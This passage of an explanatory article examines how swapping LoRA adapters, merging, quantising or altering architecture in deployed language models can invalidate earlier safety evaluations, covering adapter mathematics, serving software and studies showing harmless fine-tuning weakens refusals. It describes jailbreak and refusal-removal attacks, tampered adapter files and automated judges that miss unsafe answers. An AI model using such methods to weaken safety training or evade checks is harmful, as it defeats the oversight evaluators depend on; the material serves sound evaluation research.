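# Replacing adapters and changing the architecture of a deployed language model, and what this does to its safety evaluations

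## What a deployed language model consists of, and what a safety evaluation says about it

A deployed language model consists of a trained neural network and the software and settings that a company uses with it to answer users' requests. Companies usually modify this system after deployment. They attach extra weights for a new task, rebuild parts of the network so that it costs less to run, or connect it to tools. After each change, the results of earlier safety tests may no longer apply.

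Suppose a company licenses a general-purpose model and, in March, tests whether it will help with fraud, weapons and hacking. In May, the company's engineers attach an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. They trained the adapter on customer-service call transcripts that contain nothing harmful. The company wants to know whether the March test results still apply to the model with the adapter.

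Part of the safety report probably still applies. If the March tests showed that the model knew too little chemistry to help anyone make a nerve agent, training an adapter on a few thousand conversations about refunds is unlikely to have changed that. A finding that the model refused 98% of harmful requests would be much less secure, because the adapter acts on the same computation that produces refusals. The company therefore has to consider what each test measured before deciding whether its result still holds.

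### The network and its training

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The model's weights are the numbers that govern this computation. A large model has billions of them, arranged in matrices.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token and passes a revised list to the next layer. Inside a layer, attention updates each token's list using the lists for earlier tokens, so the list for a pronoun can include information about the noun it stands for. A second block then processes each token's list separately. In some models, this block consists of many parallel "experts", and a small routing network sends each token to a few of them. The architecture is the structure of this computation, including the layers, attention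 and experts, but not the values of the weights.

Training sets those values. Developers first train the network to predict large amounts of text and then fine-tune it, which means that they continue training on a smaller and more selective set of examples. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a common recipe: supervised fine-tuning, in which the network learns to imitate example answers, combined with reinforcement learning, which shifts the weights towards answers that earn a higher score. Safety training uses the same methods to make the model refuse harmful requests. "Base model" here means the network at the end of this whole process, ready for someone to attach an adapter. (Many researchers reserve the term for the network before any fine-tuning.)

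A model's tendency to refuse requests is stored in the same weights as its ability to write French or debug code, not in a separate component added by safety training. Later training can change this tendency unintentionally.

### The parts of a deployed configuration

Everything that determines a served model's output makes up its deployed configuration.

| Part | What it contributes | Modification that touches it |
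|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The structure of the computation | Architecture change |
| Base weights | What the network learned, including its safety training | Usually architecture change, since a new structure needs adjusted weights |
| Adapters | Added weights for a task, a customer or a style | Adapter replacement |
| Numerical precision | The number of bits that store each weight | None of the three by itself |
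| System prompt | Standing instructions ahead of the user's text | Often capability expansion, since new tools need instructions |
| Filters | Separate programs that screen requests or answers | None directly |
| Tools | Search, code execution, access to files | Capability expansion |
| Sampling and computing settings | Randomness, length of context, computing time per answer | Capability expansion |

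Adapter replacement swaps one small set of weights for another. The most common type of adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which stores the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. An architecture change alters the model's structure, for instance by removing layers or substituting a form of attention that needs less computation. In capability expansion without retraining, the company keeps the weights the same but gives the model a web browser, a longer context (the amount of text it can take in at once) or more time to work on each answer. New weights can also expand capability, as when an adapter enables a model to write in a new programming language, so one modification may belong to two categories.

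In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort changes by where in the system they occur. The model layer covers updates to the weights. The system layer covers system prompts, filters, tools and computing budgets. The surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot and its API, and switches from one model to another mid-session. They also distinguish a family name such as "GPT-5", which refers to a product line, from a snapshot identifier, which refers to one fixed version. If a test report gives only the family name, readers can't tell which version the testers used.

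### An evaluation as evidence for a claim

A safety evaluation is evidence for a claim about one deployed configuration under stated test conditions. Educational measurement has long treated validity in a similar way, as a property of a particular interpretation and use of test scores rather than of the test alone. Reynolds (2026) applies this idea to AI in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* and points out that when a developer tests "the model" and a customer uses "the model", the shared name can easily hide differences between the two.

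Reynolds allows two findings to be chained together only if they match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or if separate evidence bridges the difference. In the customer-service case, the object in March was the base model without an adapter. The population was a list of harmful requests, perhaps all in English. The conditions might have been single questions with no system prompt, and the outcome was the share of answers that a grader marked unsafe. By May the object had changed, and the conditions probably had too, because a customer-service product normally has its own system prompt.

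Developers face the same problem before release. Unless it states otherwise, xAI reports Grok 4.20's results for the final deployed checkpoint, a saved state of the weights. But the outside evaluators who tested the model's refusal policy used an early snapshot. Applying their findings to the released model requires a further argument about how much the model changed in between.

Test conditions can affect a safety score as much as the model does. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave leading models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. On most of the benchmarks, the format changed the score by about 5 to 20 percentage points, and one model scored 90% on a bias benchmark with the options and 99% without them. Gringras scored the two formats by different methods, and so attributes the gap to the test procedure and does not claim that the models became safer.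 A company that tested its model in one format before replacing an adapter and in the other format afterwards could record a ten-point change unrelated to the adapter.

### Capability, behaviour and outside safeguards

*Best Practice* (2026), guidance for third-party testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, distinguishes between capability evaluations, "propensity" evaluations and tests of safeguards. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union.

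A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers draw out its full ability, which may mean rewriting prompts until the model stops misreading or declining the task. In biology, for example, OpenAI's 2025 documentation for GPT-5 defined "High" capability as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating severe biological harm. OpenAI applied the label to GPT-5's reasoning model as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model met this definition. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies all three models of a later family as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

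A behaviour evaluation, equivalent to the network's propensity evaluation, measures what the model does in given conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety document for an October update to two existing models, covers jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusal training), prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in material the model reads) and obedience to restrictions. Such results depend closely on the situations tested. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real use.

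A safeguard test measures protections that sit outside the neural network. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how classifiers screen prompts to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for topics such as biology and cybersecurity. When a classifier flags a prompt, the system either refuses it or hands it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Testers would count the dangerous prompts the classifiers miss and the harmless ones they flag.

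Sources differ on whether refusal tests evaluate a model's behaviour or its safeguards. The International Network groups them with safeguard tests, and xAI lists refusal training among its safeguards. That is reasonable if the question is what protects the public. For a modified model, it is more useful to classify protections by where they are located. Refusal training is in the weights, where an adapter or a new architecture acts on it directly, so refusal tests count as behaviour evaluations. A filter on incoming prompts is a separate program, and an adapter swap does not change how it works. A filter on outgoing answers is also unchanged, but it now screens text in a different style from the text on which the company measured it, and that alone may change its error rate.

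Two recent releases show why the results need separate treatment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presents Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards, and thezvi's newsletter analysis *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports the same arrangement for their successors. A capability finding about the underlying model is therefore relevant to both configurations, but a finding about Fable's filters is not relevant to Mythos. With GPT-6.2, capability and behaviour moved in opposite directions. OpenAI's statements, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describe the models as the most capable it has released for cybersecurity but also report a decline in their resistance to jailbreaks, after which the company adjusted their refusal boundaries.

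### The unsafe response rate and its scoring

Most behaviour results in this field are unsafe response rates, meaning the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with. Many papers call this the attack success rate. Few teams can read thousands of answers by hand, so most score them automatically. The crudest method searches each answer for refusal phrases such as "I cannot help". Other methods use a safety classifier, which is a model trained to label text as harmful or harmless, or a judge model, which is a general-purpose language model that grades answers under written instructions.

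The rate of unsafe answers reported in *Mood Matters* (2026) depends on several decisions about how to measure it. The researchers used a classifier called WildGuard and counted an answer as unsafe only if WildGuard marked it both compliant and harmful. They checked a sample of 120 answers by hand and agreed with the classifier on 91.7%. They also gave the model ten tries at each request and counted the request if any try produced an unsafe answer. This rule is appropriate for modeling a persistent attacker, and it raises the rate steeply. If a model gave unsafe answers on 5% of tries, independently on each try, its rate would be about 40% with ten tries per request.

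In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested how much the measured success rate of an attack depends on the evaluator that scores the answers. They attacked two older open models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, with 520 harmful requests, appending an optimised string of characters to each request. Eight automatic evaluators then scored the same 1,040 answers, and the success rates they produced ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight agreed on 928 answers, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 that a human reader had marked as successful attacks.

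Two of the evaluators ranked the models in opposite order. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark rated Llama-2 weaker, with 4.4% against 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama-3 weaker, with 7.7% against 3.5% for Llama-2. The human labels showed almost no difference, at 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. HarmBench's classifier missed many of Llama-3's answers to requests for fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's tool flagged dozens of Llama-3's answers that the human annotator judged acceptable, nearly all of them refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The results also depended on the cutoff. On one judge's five-point scale, counting scores of 3 and above gave 4.6%, and counting only the top score gave 1.3%. The human labels came from one annotator, so they are only a reference point.

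*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that agreement among a panel of judges does not guarantee that they are correct, since they may share the same blind spots. Even clear instructions can fail to prevent errors. In *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a judge explicitly told to treat empty affirmative replies as harmless still gave them an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1.

Large effects show up regardless of the judge. When Wan and colleagues switched to an attack that removes the internal signal associated with refusing, every evaluator recorded an unsafe response rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher. A 60-point jump after a modification is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the judge. A move from 4% to 5% could be, so testers need at least the same judge, instructions and cutoff before and after the change. Even that may not be enough, because an adapter that made refusals longer and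 more specific could raise the rate under a classifier that reacts to the word "bomb", without making any answer more dangerous.

### Two hard cases

Suppose the company permanently merges its customer-service adapter into the base weights. The system no longer has a separate adapter file and appears to have a new base model, but apart from rounding, it computes the same thing as the base model with the adapter attached. This is because (W + D)x = Wx + Dx, where W is an original weight matrix, D is the adapter's change to it and x is the input. Merging a new adapter therefore counts as adapter replacement. Tests of the model with that adapter attached also apply to the merged version, subject to a check on rounding, but the merge doesn't make tests from before the adapter was added any more applicable. Unless the company kept a copy of the original weights, it can no longer easily remove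 the adapter.

A provider can also leave the adapter alone and serve the model's weights at lower numerical precision, which is called quantisation. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values and four bits only sixteen, so going from sixteen bits to four rounds nearly every weight, and the weights are no longer strictly the same. The provider has done no training and has not changed the layers or attention. Abraham and Bucknall class quantisation as a change to the model layer, alongside retraining. The International Network treats it as part of how a provider serves the model, and warns that providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

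Both descriptions are accurate, and under either one quantisation produces a new deployed configuration. It is not an adapter replacement, and it does not meet the definition of an architecture change, because the structure of the computation stays the same. It is still best studied alongside architecture changes. Companies make both mainly to cut the cost of running a model, often together, and neither is intended to change how the model responds to harmful requests.

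## How adapters are attached, replaced and combined

A LoRA adapter like the one the customer-service company would use is tiny compared with the model it modifies. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft developed the method in *LoRA* (2021) because fine-tuned copies of large models had become too expensive to store and serve. Each fine-tuned copy of GPT-3 took up 350 gigabytes, so copies for a hundred tasks would have needed about 35 terabytes. With LoRA, a company keeps one copy of the model and a file of about 35 megabytes for each task, which comes to about 354 gigabytes for a hundred tasks.

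### The LoRA formula

For each weight matrix that the adapter modifies, the adapted model uses

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here W₀ is the base model's matrix, with d rows and k columns, and training leaves it unchanged. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W₀. The developer chooses the rank r, which is far smaller than d and k, and the constant α (alpha). BA is multiplied by α/r before it is added to W₀, so this fraction sets the strength of the adapter's effect. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) used a rank of 16 and an α of 32, which doubles BA.

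For an input x, the layer computes W₀x + (α/r)BAx. A reduces the k numbers in x to r numbers (16 for a rank-16 adapter), and B expands those into d numbers, which the layer scales by α/r and adds to its usual output. Before training, A holds random values and B holds zeros, so a new adapter has no effect until training changes B.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in a model with seven billion weights, holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 weights each, so the adapter adds 131,072, or 0.78% of the matrix's original number. Doubling the rank doubles this share. The share for a whole model is often lower, because developers can leave some matrices without adapters. Hu and colleagues adapted only two of the attention matrices in each layer to get their 35-megabyte file.

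That percentage is a poor guide to how much an adapter changes behaviour. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough to adapt GPT-3 to their tasks, although the full rank of the matrices was 12,288. This fits their hypothesis that a trained model needs only a simple change to take on a new task. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found that an adapter can also greatly weaken refusals when a small share of unsafe examples is mixed into its training data.

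A small adapter does not make training much quicker, because each training example still has to pass through the whole network. Hu and colleagues cut the time needed to fine-tune GPT-3 by only about a quarter. Most adapters take little compute to train because their developers use few examples, which matters for laws that set thresholds by training compute.

### Adapters compared with fine-tuning, prompts and filters

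Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model freely. LoRA limits the change to a low rank, and raising the rank brings what it can learn close to what full fine-tuning can. The practical difference is that LoRA leaves the base model intact, so many adapters can share it. Some older adapter designs also kept the base intact, but they inserted extra layers that had to run one after another. Hu and colleagues found that these layers increased latency by 21 to 30% on a mid-sized GPT-2 handling short requests one at a time.

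A system prompt changes none of the model's weights. An engineer can quickly read and edit its text, but the model has to process it with every request. *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) compared supplying a set of safety policies through the prompt with supplying them through an adapter. Queries averaged 2,082 tokens with the prompt and 577 with the adapter. However, nobody can read the policies from the adapter's weights, so testing is the main way to find out which ones the model follows.

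A filter sits outside the model, so a company can change either one without changing the other. The February 2026 entries in Apple's *Foundation Models updates* list a new on-device language model and, separately, new guardrails that block harmless content less often. Either change could have made an app start answering a question it used to refuse. To find out which one did, a developer would have to test the model and the guardrails separately.

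### Replacing an adapter, step by step

Suppose the customer-service company has trained a second version of its adapter and wants to deploy it without shutting anything down. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, the documentation for a widely used open-source serving program, explains how to do this.

To attach an adapter, the operator sends the server a name for it and the location of its file, and the server loads the A and B matrices alongside the base model. In a large service that runs on many machines, each machine that will use the adapter needs a copy. NVIDIA's Dynamo software can load and unload adapters without restarting worker processes. AIBrix's *Lora Dynamic Loading* describes a system that makes up to five attempts to load an adapter on a machine and moves to another machine if they all fail.

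The server then has to check the adapter against the base model. At a minimum, every pair of matrices must fit the matrix it modifies, and the rank must not exceed the limit the operator set at start-up. A stricter check compares an identifier for the exact version of the base model. In vLLM, an operator can optionally record the base model's name with the adapter, but the older form of the command leaves the name blank.

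Next, the company directs requests to the new version. In vLLM, the adapter's name goes in the request's model field, and the server can process that request at the same time as requests for the base model or other adapters. Alternatively, the company merges the adapter into the base weights and serves the result as a single model. Once no requests depend on the old version, the company unloads it by name.

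vLLM also offers a shortcut that replaces the adapter's weights and keeps its name. This is useful in reinforcement learning, where training produces new weights continually. In a customer-facing product, it means that "customer-service" can refer to one set of weights on Monday and another on Tuesday, while the requests look exactly the same. In a test record, the adapter's name is then as ambiguous as a product family name, but a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code computed from its contents, would settle the matter.

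The same adapter file can give different results under different server settings. To save time, a vLLM operator can apply an adapter to only some of the matrices it was trained for. A company that tested the whole adapter and then served only part of it would be serving an untested configuration.

Loading adapters while the server is running also creates a security risk. With one optional plug-in, a request that names an unknown adapter can make the server search for it and load it, even from listed repositories on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. vLLM's developers advise against loading any adapters during operation unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted. Otherwise, anyone who could tamper with the adapter files could change how the model responds without changing the base weights.

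### Merged and unmerged serving

A merged model is the same size as the base and runs at the same speed, and *BaLoRA* (2026) presents merging as the normal last step before use. But merging is less efficient for a company with many adapters. GPUs, the chips that run most language models, are efficient because they process requests in batches, and a merged model can only batch requests that use the same adapter.

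In *S-LoRA*, Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) kept the adapters separate. Their system computes W₀x for the whole batch in one operation, whichever adapters the requests use, and then adds each request's own BAx. For the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, computing BAx takes under 1% as many multiplications as computing W₀x. The system stores all the adapters in main memory and copies to the GPU only those the current batch uses. It also predicts which adapters the next batch will use and copies them early.

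They compared this with two alternatives by measuring requests completed per second, using Llama-7B and rank-8 adapters on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

| Adapters available | S-LoRA, unmerged | A merged copy for each adapter | One adapter at a time, switched between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | Out of memory | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | Out of memory | Not run |
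| 2,000 | 7.61 | Out of memory | Not run |

The merged copies ran out of memory because each one contains the whole model. At sixteen bits per weight, a copy of Llama-7B takes about 14 gigabytes, so five copies nearly fill the GPU. The last column is a less fair comparison because the software it measures lacked S-LoRA's batching and memory management. Sheng and colleagues therefore also built merging into their own system. Merging was faster with a single adapter but slower with more than two, mainly because the GPU was underused during each switch.

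The speeds are for 2023 hardware and software. vLLM couldn't serve unmerged LoRA adapters then, but now does so as a standard feature. The trade-off remains because it comes from the arithmetic. A company with one heavily used adapter gains by merging it, but merging is hardly practical for a company with hundreds of customers who each have their own adapter.

Unmerged adapters are also easier to reverse, because the base model is unchanged and the operator only has to stop selecting the adapter. To undo a merge, Hu and colleagues suggest subtracting BA (with its scaling) and then adding the next adapter's product. The subtraction recovers W₀ in exact arithmetic, but computers round. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and subtracting 0.004 then gives 0.996. These errors are small but can build up over many swaps, so a company that wants the exact weights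 its testers examined should reload a saved copy.

When adapters are served unmerged, the same server can answer two consecutive requests with different weights, so testers have to specify the adapter in every request. A test script that leaves the adapter field at its default may well test the base model instead.

### Adapters and the version of the base

An adapter is a correction to one particular set of base weights. Write D for (α/r)BA, and suppose the provider updates the base from W₀ to W₁. If the company keeps its old adapter, the model now uses

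W₁ + D = (W₀ + D) + (W₁ − W₀)

which is the old adapted model plus the provider's update. The company may have tested W₀ + D, and the provider may have tested W₁, but the sum of the new base and the old adapter is new to both of them.

If an update to the base model changes the width of its layers, the adapter's matrices no longer fit and it fails to load, so someone notices the problem. If the update changes only the values of the weights, the adapter loads normally. After a light update, it may work almost as well as before. After a heavy one, it may push the computation in a direction that no longer means what it meant during training, and loading the adapter would not reveal this.

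An adapter can load but work incorrectly even on the right base model. Developers store adapters for mixture-of-experts models in two different layouts, and when a vLLM server accepts both, the operator has to declare which one a file uses. vLLM doesn't check the declaration, so if it is wrong, the adapter loads without an error message, but its weights go into the wrong places and the model produces garbage. A quick trial would easily catch that, but it would miss a modest drop in how often the model refuses.

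Apple tried to prevent such mismatches on its own devices. Its technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), describes a framework that let app developers use the language model built into Apple's devices and train LoRA adapters for it. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, each version of the training toolkit came with the files of a specific system model, and developers had to train a separate adapter for each version. An adapter took up about 160 megabytes, and each phone downloaded only the one that matched its system. Apple recommended evaluating every adapter in a standard way on every model version, and told developers to test for safety as well.

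Developers who examined the toolkit in August 2025 reported that it wrote a signature of the base model into each adapter file. The operating system checked this signature against its own model and rejected the adapter if they didn't match. For a while the toolkit lagged behind the trial version of the operating system, and newly trained adapters failed to load.

Apple has changed the on-device model at least twice since then, in version 26.4 of its operating systems, which applech2 (2026) dates to 24 March, and in version 27. Both times it asked developers to test their prompts again. But it lists only one toolkit release, 26.0.0, for all of version 26, so it isn't clear whether adapters from before 26.4 continued to run on the weights they were trained with. *Foundation Models Custom Adapter Diagnostics*, an unofficial troubleshooting guide, lists a fall in accuracy after a system update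 as a known fault and attributes this to an unannounced change of base model. The explanation is plausible but not backed by measurements.

Apple has dropped support for custom adapters. The 26.0.0 toolkit was its last, and it doesn't work with version 27. In *Adapter Problem*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer told alex_und3r that the company had announced the end of support at its 2026 developer conference, and suggested using the base models or supplying a custom one. In another thread, *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a developer whose apps depended on adapters was hoping for a new toolkit and was also told that support had ended. When users of such an app upgrade their phones, the developer has to replace the adapter with something else, and any safety tests of the old combination were done on a product those users no longer have.

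### Combining adapters by addition and by routing

A company may want two adapters at once, say one for customer service and one for Spanish. The simplest method is a weighted sum:

W = W₀ + w₁D₁ + w₂D₂

where D₁ and D₂ are the two adapters' changes and w₁ and w₂ are strengths that the company chooses. The result is one fixed set of weights, which the company can merge. The formula is linear, but the network isn't. Each layer also receives input that the adapters have already altered in earlier layers, so half the strength doesn't produce half the effect, and two harmless adapters needn't make a harmless pair.

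Software can also combine adapters in ways that look equivalent and aren't. If a tool adds the B matrices together and the A matrices together, and then multiplies, it gets

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

Neither adapter's training produced the last two terms. A correct sum of two rank-16 adapters can have a rank of up to 32. To store it as a rank-16 adapter, a tool has to approximate it, usually by keeping only the 16 strongest directions of the weight change.

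Marchenko Breneur and colleagues use the same approximation on single adapters. Their method weakens the parts of a finished adapter that depart from an estimate of the direction in which safety training moved the model, then saves the result at the original rank. The corrected file has the same structure as the one the developer trained, so nobody can tell from its format that it has been altered.

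Routing chooses one adapter for each request instead of summing several. For example, it can match a customer's account to that customer's adapter. Some speech models come with an adapter that should apply whenever the input includes audio, and vLLM can select it automatically. But vLLM allows only one adapter per prompt, and if a prompt contains two types of input that each have a default adapter, it applies neither. A company that tested audio and images separately would have tested both adapters, but a user who sent audio and an image together would get the base model.

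A router can also be a small trained network that picks an adapter for each token at each layer, like the router in a mixture-of-experts model. With four adapters and 32 layers, a single token can take any of 4³², or about 18 quintillion, paths through the model. Testers can't check every path, so they have to treat the router as part of the model and test the whole system on realistic requests. Retraining the router changes that system, even if the adapters stay the same.

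### Adapters produced on demand

Pathmanathan and Huang's Compliance2LoRA generates adapters with a hypernetwork (a network that outputs the weights of another network) instead of storing finished ones. They designed it for services whose users come under different safety policies depending on their age, location or preferences. If a service can switch each of n policies on or off, there are 2ⁿ combinations, and it would otherwise need a separately trained model for each.

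In this system, a fixed model first turns the text of each policy into a list of numbers. A trainable attention step combines the lists, leaving out any policy the operator has switched off, and another network turns the combined list into A and B matrices. These modify seven matrices in each layer of the language model, spread across the attention block and the feed-forward block. To keep the generator small, every layer receives the same A and B.

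To train the generator, Pathmanathan and Huang first collected the language model's answers with and without particular policies in its prompt. The generator then learned to produce adapters that made the model give the same answers without the policy text. A second round of training used pairs of answers to teach the generator to favour the one that fitted the active policies. With all policies on, the adapted models were at least as safe as the alternatives by Pathmanathan and Huang's measure.

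Pathmanathan and Huang ran a harder test, on combinations of policies that had no examples made for them in the training data. They took three policies, on misinformation, privacy and sexual content, and switched off two at a time. The models reasoned less about both missing policies, which is encouraging, but the result covers only pairs drawn from three policies, in models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. A service with eight policies would have 256 combinations, some of which would leave out five or six policies at once.

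### The number of configurations to test

How a company combines adapters determines how many distinct models it could serve from the same files, counting the base model with no adapter.

| What the company allows | Configurations with N adapters | With 20 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter per request, or none | N + 1 | 21 |
| Up to two adapters at full strength | 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 | 211 |
| Any subset at full strength | 2ᴺ | 1,048,576 |
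| Any subset, with four possible strengths for each adapter | 5ᴺ | About 95 trillion |

A hypernetwork with 20 policies that can each be switched on or off has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible settings. Compliance2LoRA avoids training and storing a separate model for each setting, but evaluators still need to know how the model behaves in each one. Testing them one at a time, at an hour each, would take about 120 years.

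Most of these configurations will never serve a request, and many of those that do will behave almost identically. Testers can estimate how a typical configuration behaves from a random sample, but the sample is much less useful for judging the worst one, which is usually the one that matters for safety. If only a handful among a million were bad, the sample would probably include none of them.

A company can test every configuration it serves if it limits which adapters customers can use and combine. If its server accepts at most one adapter per request, from a list of 20 approved files identified by their hashes, there are 21 configurations to test, including the base model alone. Allowing pairs raises the number to 211, which is still manageable with automated tests. If customers can mix adapters freely and set the strengths themselves, the company will be serving models that nobody has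 tested, even if it checked each adapter carefully beforehand.

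## How replacing an adapter changes safety results

By late 2023, Meta had released the weights of Llama-2 with a guide that recommended fine-tuning, and OpenAI had just begun to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own data. Both companies had trained these models to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether the models would still refuse such requests after a customer fine-tuned them.

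They wrote 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use prohibited by the companies' policies, and GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5. Their unsafe response rate is the share of answers that scored 5. Deliberately training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it comply with almost any request. But the models also became less safe after one pass through ordinary public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct is used to train models to discuss images.

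| Model | Training data | Unsafe response rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more consistently than other refusals, so an average over all kinds of harm is a poor guide for a company that worries about fraud. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety, but extra passes through the data did not necessarily do so.

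The Llama-2 figures come from full fine-tuning, so they don't show that an adapter would do the same. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which LoRA adapters trained on Dolly weakened refusals, even though the base weights were unchanged. Average harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose substantially over the unmodified models, to 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.20 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.22 for Qwen2.5-32B.

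### How far the scores move by chance

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways of preventing this loss, but found that they didn't know how much a safety score would change if they repeated the same experiment. They did the work at Canada's National Research Council for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and presented their results at a workshop in August 2025.

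They used two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, loaded at four-bit precision. For each model, they trained LoRA adapters on Dolly and on a sample of Alpaca. Each dataset had 14,624 question-and-answer pairs and no safety-related questions. They ran every training job five times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of training) and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. This produced 100 checkpoints, and a further experiment on Llama added 50.

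Each checkpoint answered the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model classified each answer by whether it gave substantial help. Fraser and colleagues ran the test at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, and again at 0.7, where the choice is partly random.

The unsafe response rate rose substantially for both models on both datasets, but the size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. The range was widest for Llama after four passes through Dolly, from 73% to 82%. That is a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests between adapters that a developer would describe identically. Scores also varied when the same checkpoint was tested repeatedly, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. The higher temperature raised Llama's average rate but had no discernible effect on Mistral's.

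In a further experiment, Fraser and colleagues trained the Llama model on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions. The unsafe response rate stayed far lower than with the human-written answers. After one pass through the Dolly questions, the model was safer than before training, but by the end it was slightly less safe. Both experiments used LoRA and four-bit loading, so these can't explain most of the increase in unsafe responses after training on the human-written answers. A more likely explanation is that the content or format of those answers was new to the model.

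The size of the rise is harder to interpret because Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the versions released without instruction training. If they used those versions, the models had little refusal training to lose, and part of the rise may reflect the models first learning to answer instructions. Whichever versions they used, the variation between seeds is a problem for testers.

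The score also doesn't measure how bad the answers are. When a prompt asked for insults to use at a family dinner, one Llama checkpoint replied with a bland remark about the economy, and the judge counted this as compliance. The judge also counted a Mistral checkpoint's list of crude insults as compliance. On a separate toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the Llama answer scored 0.04 and the Mistral answer scored 0.90.

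The customer-service company can therefore only roughly predict one adapter's score from a test of another, even if engineers train both on the same transcripts with the same settings. It has to test the adapter file it will deploy, preferably several times.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and more than one could be at work.

Replacing an adapter can change safety results partly because refusal depends on a small part of what the network computes. The numbers a layer holds for a token can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space can represent a property, such as whether the model is about to refuse. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Arditi and colleagues that traced refusals to a single direction. If refusal depends so heavily on one direction,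 an adapter can do a lot of damage to it without changing much else in the model.

In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) looked for damage from LoRA adapters inside Llama-2-chat-7B. They trained a simple classifier on the original model's activations at each layer to distinguish harmful prompts with safe replies from harmless ones. When they applied the same classifiers to versions with LoRA adapters, accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer. The information may have been encoded differently rather than lost, since the classifiers would miss it in either case. But the model's later layers also learned to use the original encoding, so a change in encoding could be enough to stop the refusal.

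Li and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Training adjusts an adapter along the gradient, the direction that most quickly reduces error on the training examples. If harmless prompts partly activate the weights responsible for safety, the gradient for a harmless task overlaps with those weights. They prove that the overlap exceeds γσ, where γ (gamma) measures how strongly the harmless prompts activate the safety weights and σ (sigma) is the smallest singular value of the gradient at the layer's output. This explains why training on refunds can affect refusals, but it doesn't show that the change makes the model less safe, and the bound is uninformative if σ is zero.

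Another explanation is that an adapter changes the first few words of an answer. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Qi and others, who found that safety training mainly affects these words. The rest of the answer depends on them, so a model that has written "I can't help with that" will most likely continue refusing, while one that has written "Here are three ways to" will most likely continue with a list. A modest change in the odds of the opening can therefore change the whole answer. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time, or at odds of 49 to 1. If an adapter divides those odds by seven, to 7 to 1, the model refuses 87.5% of the time and its unsafe response rate rises from 2% to 12.5%. Training on thousands of answers that all begin by doing what the user asked could plausibly have that effect.

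### Narrow training data and emergent misalignment

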